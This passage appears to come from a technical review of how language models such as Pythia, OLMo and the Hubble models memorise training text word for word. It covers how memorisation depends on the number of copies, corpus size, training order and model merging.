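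In every family, the text reproduced by the largest model includes a smaller share of structured text and a larger share of free text than the text reproduced by the smallest. Larger models still reproduce more code, but their recall of prose grows faster. Between Pythia 160M and 12B, the number of reproduced GitHub sequences rose fourfold, from 2,082 to 8,380, while the number from general web pages rose 28-fold, from 51 to 1,427. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use the meaning of prose to memorise it, which is plausible but untested.

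Chen and colleagues' free-text share for OLMo 2 is too high. They attribute the high share to a domain called "default" that mixes several kinds of text, all of which they counted as free text. By their own counts, though, "default" adds only 4 or 5 percentage points, while FLAN adds 21 to 25. A collection of mathematical code called algebraic-stack appears to add another 10 to 12, although they classed it as structured for OLMo 1. Without "default" and algebraic-stack, the free-text share for OLMo 2 32B would fall from 48% to about 33%, and FLAN would make up most of the remainder.

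The Pythia rows also have a problem, because GitHub alone supplied 78.7% of the sequences in the 12B model's domain counts, more than the table gives for all structured text. But there is plenty of other evidence that Pythia mostly memorises code. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* found higher memorisation rates on GitHub than on Wikipedia or a collection of company emails at every model size tested, although the 6.9B model scored below the 2.8B one on GitHub. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) ranked 4,000 Pile documents by how well a Pythia model reproduced them, and 28 of the top 30 came from GitHub.

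Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined what the deduplicated Pythia models had memorised in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. Most of the memorised sequences had at least six duplicates in the Pile, a category they called recitation. The recited prose was largely web page boilerplate, religious liturgy, software licences and other legal language, and the recited code was largely standard HTML, CSS and JavaScript from web pages.

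Reconstructed sequences, which repeat a phrase or count upwards, were more often code than prose, and the prose examples were often chapter indexes. Recollection, which covers everything else, rose from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the 70M-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12B-parameter model.

### Predicting what a large model will memorise

Before a long training run, a developer could cheaply train a small model on the same data and test whether it memorises a sensitive passage, such as someone's medical details. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to check whether such a test predicts what the large model will memorise.

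The last two columns of the first table give precision and recall. Precision is the share of the small model's memorised sequences that the large model also memorised, and recall is the share of the large model's memorised sequences that the small model also memorised. Against the 12B model, the 70M model had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 19.7%, while the 6.9B model had a precision of 88.4% and a recall of 79.5%.

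High precision means that if a small model memorises a passage, the large one very probably will too. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) similarly found that over 90% of highly memorised sentences were also highly memorised by a larger model. But the developer needs assurance that the large model will not memorise a passage, which requires high recall. A test on the 70M model would miss 803 out of every 1,000 sequences that the 12B model reproduces.

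The 70M model's failure to reproduce a sequence is therefore very weak evidence that the 12B model will also fail. The 12B model reproduces about 1.3% of the sequences that the 70M model does not, hardly less than its rate of 1.62% for all sequences. For sequences that the 6.9B model does not reproduce, the rate falls to about 0.34%. But a trial run of the 6.9B model on the same data takes more than half as much computation as training the 12B model.

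Testing an early checkpoint of the large model also misses many of the sequences that the final model memorises. After 16% of training, the 12B model's checkpoint predicted the final model's memorised sequences with a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 50.0%. The figures for the 6.9B model were almost the same, at 91.9% and 51.3%. The 12B model's recall reached 71% after 58% of training and 92% after 86%, by which time the developer has paid for most of the run. An early draft of the paper gave much higher recall for checkpoints because of a coding error, so older quotations of these figures may be wrong.

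Even these results are for a favourable case, because the team tested checkpoints only on the first 23 million sequences, which all the checkpoints had already trained on. A checkpoint cannot be used to predict whether a model will memorise a passage that appears only later in training. Biderman and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive text near the start of any trial run.

A model's loss on a passage may show signs of memorisation before the model can reproduce the passage exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that Pythia 1B's average loss on passages it later memorised separated from its average loss on other passages within the first 1,000 of 143,000 batches. But these averages are over groups of 32 passages, so they don't show whether a developer could use loss to reliably predict memorisation of a single passage.

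### Shortened and altered prefixes

Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of prefix tokens that still made a model reproduce the whole suffix of a memorised passage. For Pythia and StarCoder, this was often 16 or fewer, at most half of the original 32-token prefix. Larger models generally needed fewer tokens, although most model families improved little between about 7B and 13B parameters.

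Models reproduce more passages when the prefix is longer than 32 tokens. In the 2024 study, the number of fully memorised sequences rose almost exponentially as the prefix grew, especially in the larger models. The rates in this section therefore understate how much text the models could reproduce with longer prompts.

Recall is much less reliable when the prefix contains mistakes. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took about 10,000 sequences from Biderman and colleagues' published list of memorised text and altered the prefixes by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping tokens. They counted a passage as memorised if more than half of the pairs of adjacent tokens in the original suffix also appeared in the output.

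The alterations lowered the scores of memorised passages by 0.6 and those of other passages by 0.01. Swapping tokens lowered scores the most, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The drop of 0.6 is good evidence that recall often depends on the exact wording of the prompt. The comparison with other passages is weaker evidence, because their scores were already low and had little room to fall.

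Other parts of the study are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that about 79% of memorised passages had low-redundancy prefixes, meaning that the tokens were varied and hard to guess from one another, and that these passages were twice as sensitive to alteration. Yet they conclude the opposite in the abstract, where they describe more redundant content as both more memorable and more fragile. Their printed formula for redundancy also rises as the tokens become more varied, when it should fall, so it is unclear which passages had the more redundant prefixes. Only about a fifth of the passages in a pilot run counted as memorised, which is odd because they came from a list of text that Pythia reproduces exactly.

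Chen and colleagues instead added random noise to the signals inside the models. At the highest noise level, structured text made up 91% of what Pythia 12B still reproduced, up from 74% without noise, so the noise disrupted its recall of code less than its recall of prose. In the 32B versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the proportions barely changed.

### Repeating the original test

Several of these studies rely on the published list of sequences that each Pythia model reproduced. *Don't Forget!* retested samples from this list in 2026 and found that the models failed to reproduce about 10 to 20% of the sequences, across model sizes. The samples were small, with 64 memorised passages per model, and excluded code, so the failure rate for the full list could be quite different.

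Only a small fraction of the tokens differed. The researchers suspect the cause was tiny numerical differences between the original set-up and their own hardware and software. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and a single wrong token makes the whole passage fail.

A strict exact-match test is therefore unreliable for passages near the boundary between a match and a miss. A different computer could also turn some near misses into matches, so the published rates are not necessarily 10 to 20% too high. The 12B model failed to reproduce 11.6% of the sequences that the 6.9B model reproduced, and small numerical differences may explain some of these failures, rather than the smaller model remembering text that the larger one doesn't. Generation probability is a steadier measure because a tiny numerical difference changes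 it only slightly.

Two of the Pythia sizes have further problems. Prashanth and colleagues left out the 160M model because its published list looked anomalous, and they could not tell whether a bug was responsible. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8B model because of a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the order of its training data. If the mismatch is real, comparing checkpoints from before and after a batch could mislead researchers about when that model learned a passage.

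## How does the number of exposures change word-for-word recall?

Most passages that Pythia reproduces word for word appear several times in its training data, which suggests that models learn exact wording mainly through repetition. Researchers first studied this by counting copies in existing corpora. More recently, they have planted texts in the training data a chosen number of times and measured the effect.

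### Counting copies in existing corpora

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) studied the GPT-Neo family, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile before it built Pythia. A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no heavily repeated text, so the team grouped passages by number of copies, in narrow bands such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861. They drew 1,000 passages from each band at each of ten lengths up to 500 tokens. They then gave the models all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly.

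The share of passages that the models reproduced rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies:

share reproduced ≈ a + b × log₁₀(copies)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model, and *b* is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in copies adds. Going from 10 copies to 100 has about the same effect as going from 100 to 1,000. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but they did reproduce some, so removing most duplicates will not prevent memorisation completely.

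Recall also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Longer prompts raised it too. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. These percentages are high because the sample contains far more repeated text than the Pile does. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this model memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

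To check whether the models were simply completing easy text, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an OpenAI family trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. GPT-2's training data may have included some of the same widely copied text, so a model with no exposure to the passages may complete fewer than 6% of them.

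Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found a much steeper relationship in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They let models generate text freely and counted how often training passages appeared in the output. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. It would have appeared ten times as often if the models had matched the frequencies in their data.

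The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Carlini's team supplied the opening of each passage, so a model only had to continue it, and the share of passages reproduced could not exceed 100%. In free generation, a model must also generate the opening itself, which repetition makes more likely too.

Deduplication should therefore reduce memorisation, and Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original. Deduplication reduced memorisation much less in the Pythia models, but those models trained on almost half of their deduplicated corpus twice, and the Pythia test gave them the opening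 of each passage.

### Near-duplicates

Counting only exact copies can understate a model's exposure to a passage, because lightly edited copies also teach it most of the wording. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that Shilov and colleagues found that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies.

If a lightly edited copy contributes 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, a passage with 10 exact copies and 50 lightly edited ones would be memorised about as well as a passage with 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50 exact copies. An exact search would find only 10 of those 60 copies. More heavily edited copies presumably contribute less.

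This also limits deduplication. A tool that removes only identical text would leave those 50 edited copies in the corpus, and the model would still get 80% of the original exposure to the text.

### Repetition and ease of prediction

Studies of existing corpora show that models recall repeated text better, but they cannot show how much of the difference repetition causes. Software licences and legal notices, for example, can have thousands of copies, but they are also formulaic, so a model has less to learn before it can reproduce them. If a model recalls a licence better than a paragraph from a novel, the reason could be the number of copies, the predictable style or both.

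Text with many exact copies usually has many slightly edited copies too, so a study that counts only exact copies will attribute the effect of both to the exact copies.

Comparing with GPT-2 identifies passages so predictable that a different model can complete them, but it misses many that are hard to complete without exposure yet easier than average to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) argue that it is hard to tell from observational studies whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated. They therefore chose the number of copies at random.

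### The Hubble experiment

Hubble has eight main models, which cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard models trained on filtered web pages from DCLM, a public collection. The perturbed models trained on almost the same pages in almost the same order, with extra texts inserted. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one.

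The inserted texts include 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg books and from Wikipedia articles written after the DCLM pages were collected. For other experiments, the team inserted biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller sets used fewer levels. Texts at different levels are therefore equally easy to predict on average, and those that appear 0 times serve as matched controls.

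To insert a copy, the team picked a training sequence at random, placed the text between two of its documents and trimmed the sequence to 2,048 tokens. They never split an inserted text across sequences or put more than one in the same sequence. Each model made one pass through its corpus, so a text with 16 copies had exactly 16 exposures.

To make sure the web pages did not already contain the inserted texts, the team also searched the corpus with infini-gram and removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the longer texts, less than 0.002% of the total. They dropped any short texts, such as test questions, that already appeared in the corpus. These searches could still have missed near-copies with enough small changes, but random assignment would spread those evenly over the levels.

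The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks. To check whether the different kinds of text interfered with each other, the team trained three more 1B models, each with only one group of texts. Each model gave the same results for its group as the model trained on all the groups.

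### How many copies a model needs

The number of copies needed to detect memorization depends on the test. Wei and colleagues measured the models' loss on each inserted passage and also checked whether the models, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 100 exactly. For the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the loss by a statistically significant amount, but exact reproduction started to differ only at 16 copies.

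Loss is more sensitive than the exact test because it falls when the probability of each token rises even slightly, while one wrong token is enough to fail the test. The 32-token test used on Pythia is less strict and might detect memory at fewer than 16 copies.

Another test used pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording. The team inserted one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and later checked which one the models gave a higher probability. The models began to favour the inserted wording at about four copies, well before they could recite a long passage.

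The team also used AUC to measure how well loss alone separates inserted passages from controls. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table shows results for passages from rarely downloaded books, using models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | 1B perturbed model | 8B perturbed model | 8B standard model |
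|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The standard model did not train on any of these passages, so the last column shows how far chance differences between the groups can move the score. For passages with one copy, the 8B perturbed model scored 0.539 and the standard model 0.522, which is no clear sign of memory on this test. There may be a small effect at four copies. The effect is large at 16 copies, and at 64 the score almost completely separates the passages from the controls.

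The table also shows that, for these book passages, increasing the parameters eightfold had about the same effect as increasing the copies fourfold. The 1B model scored 0.730 at 64 copies, and the 8B model scored 0.732 at 16. The 1B model's score at 16 copies is also close to the 8B model's score at four. Other kinds of text would need their own comparison.

The model's shape mattered less. The team trained 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, adjusting layer width to keep the total number of parameters about the same. The deeper models memorised slightly more.

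The team had also expected models to memorise popular books better than obscure ones, because other web pages are more likely to discuss popular books. The 1B models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8B models showed only a slight one. Writing about a book therefore seems to do little to help a model learn its exact wording, unlike near-copies of the text.

### The shape of the curve

Each of Hubble's exposure levels is four times the previous one, which makes it hard to see exactly how recall changes with the number of exposures. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, used 12 levels between 1 and 128 exposures. They divided book excerpts among these levels so that the groups were about equally easy to predict. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, about 5% of them from the books.

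They gave each model 100 tokens from a random place in an excerpt and calculated its probability of generating the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. For a model trained in the usual way, the share of extractable passages rose quickly at first and then more slowly as exposures increased, consistent with the logarithmic pattern in Carlini's study. Differences in how predictable the texts were therefore cannot fully explain that pattern.

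Recall remained low overall, with about 1% of the tested passages meeting the threshold across all levels. One reason is that the team tested random places in each excerpt, and models recalled the beginnings much better.

The curve also depended on how the model trained. Many code models, including StarCoder, learn to fill in a missing middle section using the text on both sides. During this training, the computer cuts a document into three pieces and moves the middle piece to the end. Von Arx and Dieudonné cut each copy in a different place, so the text of the repeated excerpts did not always appear in the same order.

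With this method, recall grew roughly in proportion to the number of exposures, so the logarithmic pattern is a poor guide to models trained this way. Recall was lower than with ordinary training at first but overtook it at 128 exposures. With longer test passages, the model needed more exposures to catch up.

### Dilution in a larger corpus

On nearly every test in Hubble, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens showed weaker memory than the one trained on 100 billion when both had seen the same number of copies of a text. Researchers call this effect dilution. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to corpus size, and suggest training on more data as one way to protect sensitive text.

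The table shows how much the larger corpus diluted each level. The gap is the average number of training tokens between consecutive copies, assuming the copies are evenly spread.

| Copies | Copies per billion tokens, 100B corpus | Copies per billion tokens, 500B corpus | Gap in 100B corpus | Gap in 500B corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | n/a | n/a |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 25B | 125B |
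| 16 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 6.3B | 31B |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 1.6B | 7.8B |
| 256 | 2.56 | 0.512 | 0.4B | 2.0B |

A passage with 16 copies in the smaller corpus appears 0.16 times per billion tokens. It would need 80 copies in the larger corpus to match that frequency. Hubble's closest level is 64 copies, or 0.128 per billion. If only relative frequency mattered, the model trained on 500 billion tokens should recall passages with 64 copies slightly less well than the other model recalls passages with 16. If only the number of copies mattered, the two models should recall passages with 16 copies equally well.

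Hubble's plots show that corpus size matters as well as the number of copies, since recall rises more slowly with added copies in the larger corpus. This supports dilution, but it does not establish that memory depends on relative frequency alone. Wei and colleagues graph the comparison without listing the values, and they do not report a test of whether recall after 64 copies in the larger corpus matches recall after 16 in the smaller one. Exactly how many more copies would offset a larger corpus remains uncertain.

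Forgetting could explain why relative frequency would matter. Imagine that each exposure adds one unit of memory, and that the total then fades exponentially, falling by 63% over every 25 billion tokens of other text. With a gap of *g* billion tokens between *N* exposures, the memory just after the last one is

(1 − e^(−Ng/25)) / (1 − e^(−g/25))

This gives about 4.4 units for 16 copies in the smaller corpus but only 1.4 for 16 copies in the larger one, because more of the memory fades between exposures. With 80 copies, the larger corpus gives 4.5, almost the same as 16 copies in the smaller one. The fading rate is invented, but the pattern holds whenever training lasts much longer than the memory. If a model never forgot anything, only the number of copies would matter.

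The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller Hubble corpus contains. If the same rule held at that scale, 16 copies in the smaller Hubble corpus would correspond to 2,400 copies in Llama 3's. Nobody has tested the rule over such a wide range.

Larger models also memorise more, which counteracts dilution. For the book passages, an eightfold increase in parameters made up for a cut in copies to a quarter. Under the relative-frequency rule, making the corpus five times larger has the same effect as cutting the copies to a fifth. A developer who increased both parameters and corpus size by these amounts might see little difference in how well the model recalls a given text.

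### When the exposures happen

Three studies have tested whether models remember text better if they train on it late, and their conclusions appear to disagree. Biderman and colleagues, who developed Pythia, expected models to memorise later text more. They divided the training data, in its original order, into groups of 512 sequences and counted how many sequences in each group the finished 12B model could reproduce. If position made no difference, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate.

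The counts fitted a Poisson distribution very well for both the standard and deduplicated models. The team concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, and that developers cannot prevent it by putting sensitive text at the beginning or end of training.

This test could easily miss a small trend. At the standard 12B model's overall rate of 1.62%, each group contains about 8.3 memorised sequences on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If the rate rose steadily from 10% below average at the start of training to 10% above at the end, the standard deviation would increase by about 1.4%, which would be hard to see in the graph the team used to judge the fit.

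A more serious problem is that most memorised sequences have copies elsewhere in the data. Suppose a software licence appears 100 times, spread evenly through the Pile. If the finished model can reproduce it, the test counts a success at all 100 positions. Those successes would be spread evenly over training even if the model had forgotten the early copies and remembered the licence only because of the last few.

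Hubble avoids this problem by moving all the copies of a text together. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens each. In two, all the insertions fell in the first or second half of training, and in the other four they fell within a single quarter. The texts and the numbers of copies stayed the same.

The team tracked memory of texts with 256 copies across checkpoints in four of these models, all of which received their last insertion by three-quarters of the way through training. Memory improved as the model trained on the copies, peaked after the last one and then declined. By the end of training, the model that received the texts in the first quarter no longer showed memory of them. The model that received them in the last quarter remembered more than the model with copies spread over the whole run.

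That last comparison partly reflects how closely the copies were spaced. With 256 copies in one quarter of training, the text appears about every 0.1 billion tokens, compared with every 0.4 billion when the copies are spread out. Comparing one quarter with another is fairer because the spacing is the same, and recall is still better for text shown late in training.

The learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, may also play a part. In Hubble it fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of training. Text from the last quarter had less training after it, and that training changed the weights less. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so the result is relevant in practice, but it does not separate the effect of time from that of the learning rate.

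The Pythia and Hubble findings can both be correct. In Pythia, the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model last trained on the text, because other copies may come later. In Hubble, position determines when all the exposures happen. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early so that the model forgets it. The Pythia team also suggest placing it early, but only so that developers can spot unwanted memorisation before the run ends. Early placement could make the model forget a known dataset that a developer can move as a whole, but not text that also appears on web pages throughout the corpus.

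The timing experiment used only 1B models and 100 billion tokens, so larger models might forget more slowly. The tests also measure only what a model can recall from particular prompts. Another prompt might reveal traces of text that seems forgotten, so placing text early in training does not guarantee privacy.

### Mid-training and merged models

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) also found that models remember recent text better. It compares checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B from pretraining and from mid-training, which the paper calls the cooldown phase. Text introduced in mid-training was significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had trained on it fewer times. In general, though, the model memorised text more when it was repeated more often in the training data.

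This agrees with Hubble and extends the result to a larger model with a much longer training run. The evidence about timing is weaker, though, because OLMo 2's developers did not assign text to the two stages at random. The mid-training data includes the FLAN template exercises, which are easier to reproduce than ordinary web pages, and the learning rate falls during this stage, so some of the difference could come from the type of text or the training settings.

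The same study found an unexpected effect of merging, the step in which OLMo 2's makers averaged the weights from parallel mid-training runs. The merged model's loss suggested that it fit its training data less closely than the separate models did, but it often reproduced more training text than any of them in extraction tests.

These results can both be true because greedy decoding depends on which token is most probable, while loss depends on the probability of the correct token. Suppose one of the separate models gives probability 0.99 to 49 tokens of a 50-token passage, but only 0.3 to the remaining token, where a wrong token is more probable. Its average loss is about 0.03, but it fails to reproduce the passage. If the merged model gives probability 0.8 to all 50 tokens, its loss is higher, at about 0.22, but it reproduces the passage.

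Averaging could have this effect if the separate models make mistakes at different tokens, so that the other models' predictions outweigh each mistake. This explanation is possible but not established. It would also mean the advantage is smaller when the model samples tokens at random. In the example, the merged model would generate the whole passage about once in 70,000 attempts, while the separate model would do so about once in five.

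Developers of newer models also merge checkpoints. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports averaging recent checkpoints during pretraining and choosing one such average as the final base model. These checkpoints came from a single run, whereas OLMo 2's came from parallel runs, so merging may affect memorization differently. A developer who tests only the unmerged checkpoints could still underestimate how much text the released model can reproduce.

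## Can a model recall text it saw only once or a few times?

Pythia can reproduce some passages that have only a few exact copies in its training data, but there is little evidence that it learned any of them from a single exposure. Most of the rare passages researchers have examined either have near-copies elsewhere in the corpus or follow a pattern that a model could complete without memorizing the passage. When researchers trained Pythia models on new passages once each, the models could repeat only about a dozen tokens.

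Text can be rare because few copies of it exist or because its sequence of tokens is unlikely, as in a password, a random identifier or shuffled words. The minutes of a village council may have few copies but be written in ordinary language. A sample key from a programming manual is an unlikely sequence, but it may appear in thousands of files. A password that leaked once is rare in both senses. Results for one kind of text may not hold for the other, because a model can use its knowledge of English to fill gaps in its memory of the minutes but not of the password.

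### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues call a passage recited if its 32-token suffix has more than five exact copies in the training data. If there are five or fewer, they call the passage reconstructed when it only repeats a phrase or counts upwards, and recollected otherwise.

They set the threshold at five copies because memorised and unmemorised passages differ most in loss when they have six copies, while for heavily copied text the two groups have almost the same loss. Moving the threshold to one or ten copies did not improve their predictions of which passages a model would memorise.

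| Pythia model | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Recollected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 410M | 690,726 | 46,076 | 74,238 | 9.2% |
| 1B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 1.4B | 887,549 | 49,435 | 111,120 | 10.6% |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 | 52,416 | 161,620 | 11.9% |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

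From the smallest model to the largest, the number of recollected sequences rose about 14-fold, recited sequences rose about fourfold, and reconstructed sequences nearly doubled. Even the 70M model can count upwards, so a larger model has little to gain on reconstructed sequences of that kind.

The paper prints recollection's share of the 12B model's memorised text as 11.34%, but its own counts give 13.3%. The printed figure makes recollection appear to peak in the 6.9B model. The same error affects the paper's account of training over time. The printed shares show reconstruction jumping from 3.0% to 4.1% of the 12B model's memorised text in the last seventh of training, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model had a breakthrough in learning complex templates. The counts put the final share at 2.9%, so there was no jump.

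Recollection's share of the 12B model's memorised text grew from 10.9% after 16% of training to 12.9% after 58%. The model had not yet begun its second pass over the data, so that pass cannot explain the increase.

Recollection is still uncommon. The 12B model recollected 249,733 of the 146 million sequences it trained on, or about 0.17%.

### What recollected passages look like

A recollected passage can have up to five exact copies in the corpus, and the published counts do not show how many passages have only one. Prashanth and colleagues print eight examples, all with counts of at least two. A model can also see a passage more times than it appears in the corpus, because the models were trained on part of the corpus more than once.

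Many of these passages also closely resemble other text in the corpus. The four prose examples are a Bible passage, two pieces of legal text and an encyclopaedia-style description of an Israeli settlement. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that legal and religious text should appear often in the Pile, and suggest that the model has memorised small differences between translations or numbering systems. All four code examples are templates that their pattern detector missed. One defines a function called "mode_custom_5", then an almost identical one called "mode_custom_6".

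Counts of exact copies miss lightly edited ones, which may contribute nearly as much to memorisation. A Bible verse with two exact copies and 50 close variants would still count as recollected.

Prashanth and colleagues also looked for features that predict memorisation within each category. They found that passages with few copies were less likely to be memorised if they contained a rare token, and suggest that such tokens are harder for a model to learn because it initially gives them a very low probability.

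Recited and recollected passages, however, were more likely to be memorised if the prefix was hard to predict, probably because an unusual prefix leads to only one continuation, while a common one could lead to many. A passage is therefore easiest to recall when its prefix is distinctive and the rest is fairly predictable, but a password is hard to predict even after a distinctive prefix.

These features still do not reliably identify rare memorised text. The researchers' prediction model had low precision for recollection, so many of the rare passages it flagged as memorised had not been memorised.

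### Apparent cases of learning from one exposure

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that memorisation after one exposure is probably an illusion. They found that Pythia 6.9B could continue about 9,000 of a million passages from the deduplicated Pile exactly for at least 32 tokens. They checked 2,500 of these, and 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences. Pythia trained on 146 million sequences, so this frequency corresponds to about 29 exposures, or about 20 copies in the deduplicated corpus.

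The estimate is rough because Huang and colleagues searched a sample of about 10 million sequences rather than the whole corpus, so a frequency of one in 5 million means two matches. If copies are scattered at random, a passage with 20 copies would have fewer than two matches about 38% of the time. They also searched for only 16 tokens from each passage, and a short string can be common even when the full passage is rare. This may be why they found only 6% of memorised passages below 20 copies, while Prashanth and colleagues classed 12.5% of the same model's memorised text as recollection, a category with a limit of five copies.

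Huang and colleagues then read the remaining 6%, which would be about 150 passages, and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind | Share | Why the model can complete it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt usually supplies the part that varies | Code that reads and sets a variable named in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording | A verse from Psalm 91 |
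| Induction | 17% | The text repeats or counts | A table where each row adds one to the row above |
| Composition | 8% | The prompt shows how to combine common phrases | Medical abbreviations followed by their full names |

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example of composition. When the prompt contains "AST: aspartate aminotransferase (i.e. SGOT:", Pythia 6.9B continues with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and then the matching names for another enzyme. The full sequence occurs once in the Pile, but a checkpoint saved before the model trained on that sequence produces the same continuation, so the model must have learned the names from other medical text.

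This check is more informative than a count because it shows what the model could do without the exposure. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier checkpoint could produce the sequence "or a close variant". Where it produced only a variant, the check is inconclusive, because the model may have learned the exact wording from the later exposure.

Retraining gives similar evidence. In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers took 1,000 sequences that OLMo 2 1B had memorised, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant fraction of the sequences.

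### Training on a passage once

Huang and colleagues also added new text to Pythia's training, because memorised passages alone cannot show how often a model fails to recall text it saw only once. They trained two models from the same saved checkpoint. The control model continued on the original data, while the treatment model trained on the same data with some sequences replaced by new passages. Any difference in how well the two models reproduce a new passage should therefore come from training on it.

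They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia, BBC News, GitHub, academic papers and novels, all published after the Pile's cutoff. They checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a version of each passage with its tokens shuffled.

The single-exposure test used 16 of these passages and the checkpoints of the 2.8B and 6.9B models from batch 80,000. The researchers put a passage in the first new batch, trained for 200 batches and tested the model every ten batches. The score was the longest run of tokens the model reproduced exactly when prompted with 8 to 64 tokens from anywhere in the passage.

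At a batch size of 128 sequences, the 6.9B model's average score peaked at 12 tokens. The average for shuffled passages was about five tokens, regardless of batch size or model size. Scores peaked 25 to 100 batches after the exposure and then fell. Ordinary prediction may also account for some of the 12 tokens, since the score is the best result from many prompts.

The test conditions favoured memorisation more than Pythia's real training did. Each passage in a larger batch has less influence on the change to the weights, and scores fell as the batch size rose. The test batch held about 29,000 tokens, compared with 2.1 million in real training, so the passage's share of the batch was about 73 times as large. The learning rate was also about twice the real one, and the team restarted the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which gives the first few batches an unusually large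 effect. A Pythia model of this size is therefore very unlikely to memorise 32 tokens of an arbitrary passage after one normal exposure.

The test cannot rule out occasional successes, because even 16 failures out of 16 would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. Pythia 12B recollects about one sequence in 590. If all of these came from single exposures, a test would need around 1,750 passages for a 95% chance of including one that the model recollects.

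Seeing a passage once can still affect a model, even if the model can't reproduce it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* measured how much the probability Pythia assigned to text changed after it trained on that text, then subtracted the change over the same period for text held out of training. The remaining effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. This effect is an average over many passages, and a small rise in probability is usually far from enough for exact recall.

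### Better models learn new text faster

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues inserted passages at regular intervals. They started from checkpoints at batches 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and used the same learning rate for each. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches after the same number of exposures. The 2.8B model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40.

These exposures came much closer together than they would in normal training. One schedule inserted a passage every 50,000 sequences of 256 tokens, or once per 12.8 million tokens. In the smaller Hubble corpus, passages with 16 copies appeared about 6.3 billion tokens apart. So 20 exposures in this experiment probably produce much stronger memory than 20 spread over a full training run.

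Later checkpoints have an advantage partly because they predict language better. Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from sequences that a treatment model had memorised. The control model, which had not seen the sequences, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens. To recall the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, for example, Pythia needs to memorise only the parts it cannot predict. In "thank you very much", the word "thank" depends on the model recognising the Dursleys in the prompt, but "much" depends only on "thank" and "very".

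But later checkpoints also memorised more of the shuffled passages, where knowing grammar helps little, so they seem to be better at storing sequences of any kind.

### Random letters and shuffled words

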